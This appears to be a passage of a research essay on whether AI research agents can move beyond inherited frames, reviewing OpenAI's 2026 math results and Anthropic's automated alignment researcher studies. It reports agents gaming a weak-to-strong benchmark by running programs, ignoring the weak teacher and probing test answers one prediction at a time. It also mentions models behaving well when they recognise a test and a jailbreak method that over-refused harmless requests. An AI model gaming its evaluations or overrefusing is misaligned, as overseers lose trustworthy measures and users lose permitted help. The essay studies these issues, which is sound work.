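Even on the pessimistic reading, an inherited frame may not bind a model completely. If a dissenting or neglected idea in the training text worked, a reward that depends on results could make it common in the model's answers. But the same training seems to reduce variety. In one of the experiments, the model's success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while its success rate with 256 attempts steadily fell. This kind of training may therefore make a model's attempts more alike and reduce the differences that help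 a new generation. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output recovered only some of the loss.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the research field where a computer comes closest to judging results as definitively as the rules of Go decide a winner. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The answers were correct, so checking the proofs would not have revealed that the problems had already been solved.

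A year later the claims are much larger. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems chosen by the research organization Epoch AI, in a run with a fixed budget. Then on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would put that limit at 1/2.

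OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which came to roughly one family of results for every eleven problems. One family can contain several results, and OpenAI chose both the problems and what to publish, so this ratio is not a success rate. It still suggests that the model failed, or produced nothing worth publishing, on most of the problems. The two solutions from Epoch's 68 problems came from a different model with its own budget, so that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's.

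The evidence that the results are correct is uneven. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, one contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two were related to it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, changing proofs, assumptions and citations.

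Reports differ on whether the collection has independent endorsement. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, because the group's published role was to advise on how to release the papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also treats the breakthroughs as OpenAI's claims that have not been independently verified.

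How much the model did alone is equally uncertain. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The two best-known exceptions were the result on the zeta function, whose paper people also edited for readability, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects. OpenAI has not published the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results.

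A sharper dispute concerns September's claimed solution of a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, even a valid proof could be poor evidence that the model can find new ideas.

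Mathematicians' first public comments have been mostly about correctness, credit and readability, and much less about whether any of the proofs contains a new concept or just combines known tools exceptionally well. That judgement usually takes time, because the value of a new concept in mathematics becomes clear when other people use it to prove other things, and they have to understand it first. Information Age describes a senior academic who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The professionals who learned from AlphaGo could at least replay its games. For some of these proofs, someone may have to extract the idea, as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

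Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from given definitions and axioms, so it does not settle the question of new concepts. It would accept a pointless new definition as readily as a profound one. It also does not check whether the result has already been proved, or whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the problem. Because people chose the problems, even a completely verified collection of solutions would be little evidence of whether the model can ask a good question.

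But this kind of check has a great advantage for unfamiliar ideas because the proof does not have to look plausible. A human referee or another model may reject a strange argument from an unknown source after a page. When Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". The model might be right, but one that judges by resemblance to accepted work would probably say the same about a correct and very surprising proof. A complete Lean proof of the intended statement would override the judgment of both the referee and the model, much as AlphaGo's victories overrode the advice in books of joseki.

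### Which alignment questions have a check

In all these cases, something other than expert opinion determines whether an attempt has succeeded. Each check takes little enough time and computing to allow thousands or millions of attempts, and it measures something very close to what people want. A program that finds an unexpected way to win at Go within the rules has still won. The check still has gaps, because self-play tests a program only in the positions that arise in those games. The 2023 version of the chess study by Schut and colleagues cites work suggesting that slight changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero.

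Some alignment questions have a check of roughly this kind because researchers can arrange to know the answer. For example, they can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether a new inspection method reveals it. They can also have a weak model supervise a stronger one on problems whose answers they have withheld, then score the result. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments, have worked on a problem with this kind of score. Lean could also check proofs of theorems about idealized agents.

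Each of these checks depends on an assumption it does not test. A hidden goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. A method of supervision that works where people know the answers may fail where they do not, which is the case that matters most for systems more capable than their supervisors. A theorem about an idealized agent can be correct but have little to do with any real system. When researchers count how often a model deceives its users in a test, the model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise in Go.

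There is no way to check most of the assumptions that make up a frame in alignment. Researchers can't run an experiment ten thousand times to find out whether assisted human judgement can continue to steer much more capable systems, or whether the danger comes from one system or from many interacting ones. They can turn parts of these questions into scored tasks, but they have to use their existing frame to decide which parts. An AI system trained on those tasks might find methods as surprising as AlphaGo Zero's, but its reward would be just as high if the researchers had chosen the wrong tasks.

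## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) work on alignment tasks that people choose and know how to score. The larger of Anthropic's two AAR studies is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, from August 2026. AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, and their best methods outscored the ideas of experienced human researchers. The agents had no careers to protect and tried more than a hundred methods on nearly every problem, yet they mostly used methods already popular in the literature. The way the researchers set up the task may explain much of this, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that AI systems inherit a field's frames.

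### How the August study worked

The ten failures include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (asserting something the model knows to be false), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and power seeking. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a target model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve, and three to five benchmarks on which to improve it. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

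A typical run went like this:

1. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature. They wrote an entry for each method they found, with a recipe for reproducing it.
2. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 started work in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods.
3. The AAR wrote a short paper about its first choice before training anything. The paper had to explain the method and cite at least five references.
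4. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, or that trained the target model on text from the AAR or any larger model.
5. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.
6. The AAR posted its score and code to a forum that the other four could read, then started again. This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

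Without the rule about text from larger models, an AAR could have written good answers itself and had the small model imitate them.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method raises one benchmark from 0.50 to 0.95, a second from 0.60 to 0.72 and a third from 0.40 to 0.46, it has closed 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 of the three gaps. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, which is 0.3, while the ordinary average would be 0.43. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.40, the overall score would be zero, however well the method did on the other two.

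The best method closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal, with the other results falling between these. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and rates the target model's worst behaviour in them.

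These gains are real but limited. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with samples of a few hundred questions they could only detect large losses. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Much of the improvement on the leaderboard may also not have made the models any safer, since on deception a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner.

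The choice of benchmarks also mattered. In a separate test on jailbreaks, three teams of AARs each worked on a single benchmark and improved their scores on it, but models trained with their best methods did no better on average than the untrained model on other tests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 out of 100, more than twice the score of the best accepted one. But it refused too many harmless requests and failed a check that the researchers had added because they expected this problem.

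Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result does not show that so few examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

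### Agents against human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the AARs' methods.

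The human researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best method from the automated alignment researchers (AARs) beat the best human idea on all seven. The AARs took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. The AARs' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly due to luck. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and motivation to develop stronger ideas.

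The scoring also makes it hard for anyone to succeed on the first try, because a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An AAR whose method scored zero could see which benchmark hadn't improved and fix the method. The AARs needed 14.5 hours to overtake the best of seven human ideas on jailbreaks, and 9.7 hours to overtake the best of six on deception, so their early proposals were evidently no better than the best human ones.

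The most striking published figures exaggerate how far the AARs outperformed the human researchers. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the AARs closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The first figure averages the best results from several runs, and the second averages all six human proposals. In the same summary, the best AAR method is only 20% ahead of the best human one.

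Starting from a human idea made no clear difference to the agents' scores, which is a better reason to doubt that they needed human help. Chen and colleagues ran the AARs 30 times with one of the human ideas as a starting point and 30 times without. Agents given an idea were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. As Chen and colleagues point out, the agents without a starting idea had still read a survey full of published human ideas, so the result shows that one more idea added little to what the survey already contained.

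They also tried giving each of the five AARs a different human idea, on jailbreaks. To see whether this made the search more varied, they sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the diversity of each stretch of eleven methods:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of methods in family i. H is 3 bits if all eight families are equally common and 0 if every method belongs to the same one. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of eleven methods belong to one family. The more varied teams did not score higher.

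### Why the agents used the same methods

The AARs produced 1,601 methods across the ten failures, and one or two ways of training the model dominated for each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature.

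Inherited habits are one explanation, since a model that has read many papers using a method is likely to propose it, and in this study the model read about the method again before it started. But the agents also had evidence that the method worked. On two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from imitating good answers to preference optimization about halfway through, once preference optimization was scoring better. People attached to a method might have been slower to switch.

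Another experiment suggests that the dominant approach to sycophancy was simply better than the obvious alternatives. When Chen and colleagues allowed the AARs to use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the best method closed 6% of the gap using public data and 4.5% using any permitted data. This rose to 18.7% when the AARs could also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. Each condition had only one run, but the differences are large. A system without inherited habits might also have arrived at self-distillation, much as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences. The experiment can't show whether an even better, unpublished method existed.

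The 98% figure also makes the agents look more uniform than they may have been. The five AARs did not choose the 216 sycophancy methods independently, because they could read each other's results and reuse each other's code. If one found something that worked early on, the others had good reason to build on it. Human laboratories sharing a leaderboard would probably do the same. The method also changed over time. The winning version on sycophancy was a useful new combination of two known techniques, self-distillation and activation steering. Activation steering adjusts the model's internal activity, in this case to push it away from sycophantic answers, and the adjusted model then supplied the answers for training.

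Chen and colleagues tested the influence of the literature more directly by removing the survey. Without internet access, AARs working on sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap with a survey and 20.7% without one. But AARs with the full setup, which included both the survey and internet access, closed only 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers say that repeating a condition can change the result by more than these differences, so it is not clear that the survey helped.

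Agents without the survey or the internet still did almost as well as those with everything, presumably because they had learned much of the literature in pretraining. That fits the idea that a research agent effectively reads the field twice. The agents' choice of methods is better evidence about frames than their scores are. If the agents without a survey still chose self-distillation nearly every time, that would suggest the cause was pretraining or the method's own merits. If they chose a wider range of methods, that would suggest the survey was steering the other agents.

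### A judge that required novelty

Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models rate the novelty of the ideas from 1 to 100, once for dissimilarity to published methods and once for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of the idea. The human ideas averaged 45 for dissimilarity and 42 for surprise. A matching sample of typical AAR ideas averaged 37 and 33, and the AARs' seven winning methods averaged 42 and 36.

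The human ideas were therefore a little more novel on average, but neither group's ideas were very novel. On the rating scale, a surprise score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and most solid incremental research falls between 41 and 60. A new mechanism would score above 80.

The researchers then repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but had a Claude model reject any proposal with a surprise score of 60 or less. The AARs could keep submitting new proposals until the model accepted one.

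| | Surprise: human ideas | Surprise: usual AAR winner | Surprise: winner with the judge | Gap closed without and with the judge | Effect on the Petri audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 | 23% and 34% | Worse than the usual winner |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 | 41% and 41% | Much better than the usual winner |

Requiring novelty did not lower the benchmark score on these two problems. This suggests that the agents default to standard methods but can propose others. A simple filter led the same model to propose less conventional ideas, and on power seeking, the search with the filter produced a much safer model than the usual search did.

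On sycophancy, the more novel method had a higher benchmark score but was barely better than the untrained model in the audit. The model trained with it had probably learned something specific to the benchmarks. One run on each problem is too few to tell whether novelty caused either result. Chen and colleagues conclude that greater novelty does not guarantee better generalization, but that it can move the search beyond the model's default approaches and lead to stronger methods.

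It is also unclear what the judge was rewarding. The rating guide gives 61 to 80 to combinations most researchers would not think to try, or to new components made from known ingredients. Both winning methods scored in that range, so by the guide's description they are closer to recombination than to a change of frame. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked, so they may have become better at writing proposals that a Claude model rates as surprising. A judge trained on much the same text as the agents might also miss an assumption they all share.

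### What the task ruled out

Even a very original agent could not have raised its score in this study by changing the frame. The researchers had already decided which failures mattered, which benchmarks to measure them with and what counted as an improvement, and every submission had to be a trained model. The study is an almost pure example of one of the field's most common frames, which treats alignment as the removal of named bad behaviours. An AAR that thought this approach was wrong could perhaps have said so on the forum, but that would not have raised its score.

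Other parts of the setup encouraged conventional methods within that frame. The survey presented existing methods as recipes, and each proposal needed at least five references. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning as their main approach, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the training limit of one GPU and about 30 minutes. Someone who saw only the list of methods might have concluded that the agents were biased against reinforcement learning.

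The study can't show whether human researchers converged just as much under the same rules. There was only one human idea for power seeking and four for sycophancy, so there is no human figure to compare with 95% or 98%. The appendix on the human ideas does not break them down by training method.

It does contain some hints. The five human ideas on jailbreaks gave the AARs a starting diversity of 1.9 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally common families of methods, so those ideas were fairly varied. On deception, however, the best human idea and the best AAR method shared the same core, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. Both also cited some of the same earlier papers. They differed mainly in the details. The AAR's method used pairs of examples identical except that one contained a true statement and the other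 a false one, while the human method concentrated on questions where the model had given in.

The people also had to follow the AARs' rules and cite earlier work, and a second expert checked that each proposal had a sound basis in the papers it cited. So the human ideas are not a sample of what alignment researchers would suggest if asked what the field was getting wrong. The August study is reasonable evidence that AARs prefer established methods when they have a fixed target. It provides very little evidence on whether they could question the target, which would require research without a benchmark.

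### The earlier study of weak supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given an earlier group of AARs a single problem. It was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

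PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on the correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47), while the second-best made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

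Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) found that agents made much more progress when each was given a different suggestion to start from. The suggestions were deliberately vague, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal activity or giving some training examples more weight than others. Agents without these suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

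That seems to conflict with the August result, where different starting ideas did not help. This may be because the August agents received complete proposals, while the April agents received only a direction and had to work out the rest. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance during development, the results were much worse, partly because many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work. The studies also used different models and problems, so other explanations are possible. In the versions that compared starting points, people had to introduce the variety, because copies of the same model produced little of it themselves.

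Anthropic suggests that AARs might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, by testing many ideas. This is plausible when each test takes few resources and the score is reliable. But running many tests helps less if the agents keep testing versions of the same idea.

Wen and colleagues describe a few of the April ideas as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, a method that keeps the half of the training examples where the weak teacher's answers best fit the patterns inside the strong model. It scores each example on whether similar examples have the same answer and on how many similar examples there are. People might not have chosen this combination, but the parts are familiar statistical tools. Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas are still understandable, and that checking them takes far less time than inventing them would.

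The AARs departed furthest from the researchers' expectations when they cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the programming task, the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak teacher how to tell whether a program was correct, but some AARs just ran the programs. On mathematics, an AAR noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others worked out the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

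In a sense, running the programs passes two of the tests for a new frame. The agents dropped an assumption built into the exercise, that the weak teacher's judgements were needed, and nobody led them to do it. But that assumption was the point of the exercise, because the researchers wanted methods for cases where nobody can check the answer. The score could not show whether a dropped assumption was mistaken or necessary, so the researchers had to decide which solutions to disqualify. If agents ever propose abandoning a basic assumption of alignment research, someone will have to make the same kind of decision, and may find it much harder.

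## Whether models propose new methods or new questions

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that people had chosen, so they could be original only in their methods. That originality is still valuable. The outsiders who entered biomedical subfields after a star scientist died mostly applied ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's existing questions. But a change of frame usually changes the questions too, and there is now some evidence on how often models propose their own questions.

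### Experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight machine-learning tasks, each with a numerical score, and kept them secret so that no solutions would appear online. The model describes an experiment in words rather than writing code. A separate agent runs the experiment on a single GPU and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next until it has used 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with the same agent running their experiments and no AI help in designing them.

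Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they left out of the test. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error averaged equally across the nine languages, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

To find out how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted them into four classes. The examples below are made up for the task of choosing text.

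| Class | Meaning | Made-up example | Human submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings | Use a published quality filter and try several cut-offs | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way, using each essentially as published | Use the filter together with a published rule for how often to repeat pages in scarce languages | 72% |
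| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | Rebuild the filter so that a page's score depends on which pages it has already chosen | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature | Judge the text by another language model's predictions, supposing nobody had ever done this | 0% |

None of the 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, was labelled Invented. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including experiments that had failed or that a monitor had rejected.

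The human experts invented nothing, so these results don't show a gap between models and people, and may reflect the tasks more than the researchers. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half the GPU time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its final results were only about 14% better, measured as improvement over a simple baseline. If a model can beat experts by combining published techniques, nobody had much need to invent anything on these tasks.

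The results don't show that models and people are equally inventive either. If experts invented something in 1% of attempts, 24 attempts would still include no inventions about 79% of the time. If models invented things at the same rate, 540 independent submissions would include at least one invention more than 99% of the time. So if the labels are right, models seldom invent anything on tasks like these, but people might do so noticeably more often.

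The labels may be wrong, because a language model, Claude Fable 5.0, assigned all of them. It could search the web for up to 100 turns per submission, and a search that long can turn up a partial precedent for almost anything. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report having people check the labels. It would also have been useful to test whether the labeller recognized real past inventions as new when the later literature was hidden.

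The classes also measure how new a solution's parts are, not whether it changes the frame. A labeller looking for new components might have classed special relativity as Composed, because they could have missed the assumption that Einstein dropped.

However, there are signs of progress within the fixed frame. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with less than half the experts' efficiency and Composed in all the better runs. Modified submissions were rare (at most one in 30 for any model) until GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. Stronger models may be better at everything, so this does not show that originality caused the better scores.

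Two other findings suggest that models might lack a skill they would need to question a frame. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models tested, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher who cannot tell a real anomaly from noise will struggle to notice when the field's usual assumptions have stopped working.

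Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so models had to choose their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The model usually built its own test from public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. The experts never attempted this version, so it is unclear whether they would have done any better.

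### When agents choose the question

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents more freedom. They took 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power, and repeatedly drew five related papers from one area. An agent received the titles and abstracts and had to propose a research idea with both a question and a method. Five agent frameworks, each paired with five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas. The simplest framework called the model once. The others added literature searches, revision of the model's own proposals, discussions between agents or tournaments between hypotheses. The instructions in all five called for novelty, and one required an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

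Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. One set of starting papers was about how a neural network can connect distant points in a graph. One of these papers used random walks, and another used polynomial attention. The simplest framework produced "PolyWalker", which combines the two, and a second produced "PolyWalk-LR", which also adds part of another starting paper. All five frameworks produced another way to connect distant points, and none of these ideas addressed whether the connections mattered or whether a graph was the right way to represent the data.

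In computer science, mathematics, physics, chemistry, materials science and engineering, the agents almost always kept an existing question, but in sociology and business they proposed new questions much more often and new methods less often. Tang and Yang suggest that new events in society and business regularly raise new problems, whereas natural scientists and engineers more often look for new ways to solve established ones. If so, the agents may have learned each field's habits along with its content. Alignment research could follow either pattern, because it borrows its methods from computer science but new AI systems keep raising new questions.

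The share of ideas with a question new to science is probably below 10.5%, because a question missing from five papers may be well known elsewhere. Tang and Yang also give no comparable figure for human papers. Most scientists work on questions they did not invent, and Kuhn's account of normal science suggests that their figure would be low too. The labels are also uncertain. The three language models that judged whether each question was new disagreed about 26% of the ideas, more than twice the share counted as having a new question.

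The prompts also discouraged new questions. The simplest asked for an idea "grounded in the literature above", and another told the agent to keep its focus on a particular paper when choosing a problem. A student given those instructions would probably stay close to the five papers. The figure is better evidence of what current research agents do by default than of what the underlying models can do.

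### Whether the ideas cover less ground

Tang and Yang measured how widely the ideas in each area were spread. They converted each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of two ideas, scaled to length 1, then

distance = 1 − e₁·e₂

The distance is zero if the embeddings are identical and grows as the ideas become less alike. On average, two AI ideas from the same area were 0.554 apart, compared with 0.599 for two human papers. This modest difference of about 7.5% appeared in every field except mathematics.

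The AI ideas were also closer to the average of the starting papers than were later human papers that cited at least one of them (0.322, compared with 0.410). This is not very surprising, because the agents had to build on all five starting papers, whereas a human paper may cite one in passing and be about something else. The comparison of spread within an area avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of narrowing.

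Ideas further from their starting papers were not necessarily more varied. Agent Laboratory, the framework that required something unlike anything seen before, produced the ideas furthest from their starting papers (0.382), but its ideas were also the most alike (0.541). This may be because its prompt requires every research plan to specify the machine-learning models it will use, whatever the field. Plans for studying forests and insurance claims may therefore both move away from their own literature and towards machine learning.

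Tang and Yang also fault the agents because their ideas covered fewer of the following year's most common keywords in their field (28.5%, compared with 36.5% for human papers) and resembled papers with fewer citations. Neither measure is a good test of a newcomer, because an idea that rejected a field's frame would probably share few keywords with most of the field's next work and have no highly cited neighbours. The keyword result is still discouraging because it suggests that the agents were not good at anticipating even ordinary research.

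The models were also far from the best available. Four were open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1% of the runs. Its ideas were the least varied, at 0.518. That doesn't suggest that stronger models will explore more widely, but one model tested on papers from a single year is weak evidence.

### New combinations and new concepts in published papers

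The same contrast appears in published research that uses AI as a tool. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied 1.13 million papers from 2004 to 2024, about 62% of which used AI in the research. They counted a paper as recombining knowledge in a novel way if it was in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that are rarely cited together. They counted it as introducing a new concept if its title or abstract contained a new phrase that at least one later paper reused.

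Papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to make an unusual combination, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase, after adjustment for field, year, team size and similar differences. Without those adjustments, AI papers were less likely to introduce a new phrase (20.6%, compared with 22.4% of the others).

How researchers used AI made a large difference. Papers that applied an existing AI model were 19.1 points more likely than non-AI papers to make an unusual combination, but only 2.3 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. For papers that adapted a model to a problem in their own field, the figures were 12.0 and 10.2 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that adapting a model forces researchers to develop new concepts connecting the model to what they are studying.

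Some of the effect on combinations is probably automatic, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. A biologist who uses image-recognition software on cells has to cite both computer science and biology, however routine the study is. Thousands of papers can each make an unusual combination by importing the same kind of tool, which may also explain how AI papers can look unusual individually while scientists who use AI work on a narrower range of topics overall.

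People wrote these papers and presumably chose most of the questions, so the results concern AI as an instrument rather than a source of ideas. A new phrase is also a weak sign of a new concept, since it may only be the name of another method. The study does give a reason to be suspicious when someone cites unusual combinations as evidence that AI is making science more original.

### Whether different models differ as people do

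Human newcomers help a field partly by pursuing different hypotheses. A developer could try to reproduce this variety by using several companies' models. In the study by Tang and Yang, the average distance was about 0.55 between two ideas from the same model, 0.570 between ideas from different models, and 0.599 between human papers. Mixing models therefore closed less than half of the gap with human papers, and combining different agent frameworks helped by a similar amount.

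Artiles and colleagues reduced research on language models to a catalogue of 273 recurring ideas. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in separate conversations, to each choose 300 promising sets of three ideas from it. About 5% of all the distinct sets chosen appeared in both selections. There are millions of possible sets, so two random selections of 300 would almost never have even one in common. The models evidently share some sense of what makes a promising idea.

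The models also repeated themselves. Artiles and colleagues calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in each selection, a measure that counts overlapping ideas only in part. Claude's 300 choices contained only 56.5 distinct ideas and Gemini's 97.4, compared with 250.4 for a random selection. When each model chose all 300 in one conversation, where it could see its earlier choices, the figures rose to 197.9 for Claude and 182.7 for Gemini. The overlap between the two models' selections also fell to 1.6%.

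Much of the repetition seems to come from running copies that don't know what the others have proposed. Human scientists differ somewhat without coordinating because they have had different teachers and careers. Copies of a model may need a shared list of ideas already taken. Unlike the forum that Anthropic's agents used, this list would not need to show which ideas had scored well.

Even when the starting ideas differ, the research process may make them more alike. Artiles and colleagues put ten of Claude's ideas through an automated system that refined each idea, ran small experiments and wrote a report. Two of the ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the reports were. For Gemini, the number rose from four to five. Ten ideas is a small sample, and the refining system may have had its own preference for interpretability. That would itself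 be a problem, because a varied set of proposals could become less varied after people have stopped checking.

### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

Artiles and colleagues think that models repeat popular ideas because they learn from the literature, where popular ideas are common. Anthropic's experiment with a novelty judge tried to counter this by rejecting unsurprising proposals. Artiles and colleagues instead take the choice of ideas away from the language model and give it to two small models trained for the purpose:

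1. A language model summarizes the methods in each paper as short statements, such as a description of a training technique. A clustering program groups similar statements, which produces the 273 ideas.
2. A small network learns to predict the next idea in a paper from the ones before it. The coherence C of a set of ideas is the average of log p, where p is the probability the network gives to each idea in turn. It is high for sets that look like the contents of a real paper.
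3. A second model learns which ideas belong together in a researcher's work. During training, it sees some of a researcher's ideas and has to pick out the rest from among other people's. To score a new set, it finds the researchers whose past work fits the set best and takes the median of their similarity scores. The unavailability U is minus this median.
4. The system ranks every set of three by a weighted sum of C and U, and a language model turns the best ones into research proposals.

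Using the median prevents one very prolific researcher from making an idea look familiar to the whole field.

The second model seems to have learned something about what researchers are likely to think of. Artiles and colleagues tested it on 2,779 researchers who first appeared in their data in 2025. For each researcher, they found three ideas that the person had used in different papers but never together, and removed those ideas from the record they gave the model. The model ranked the correct set above another researcher's about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

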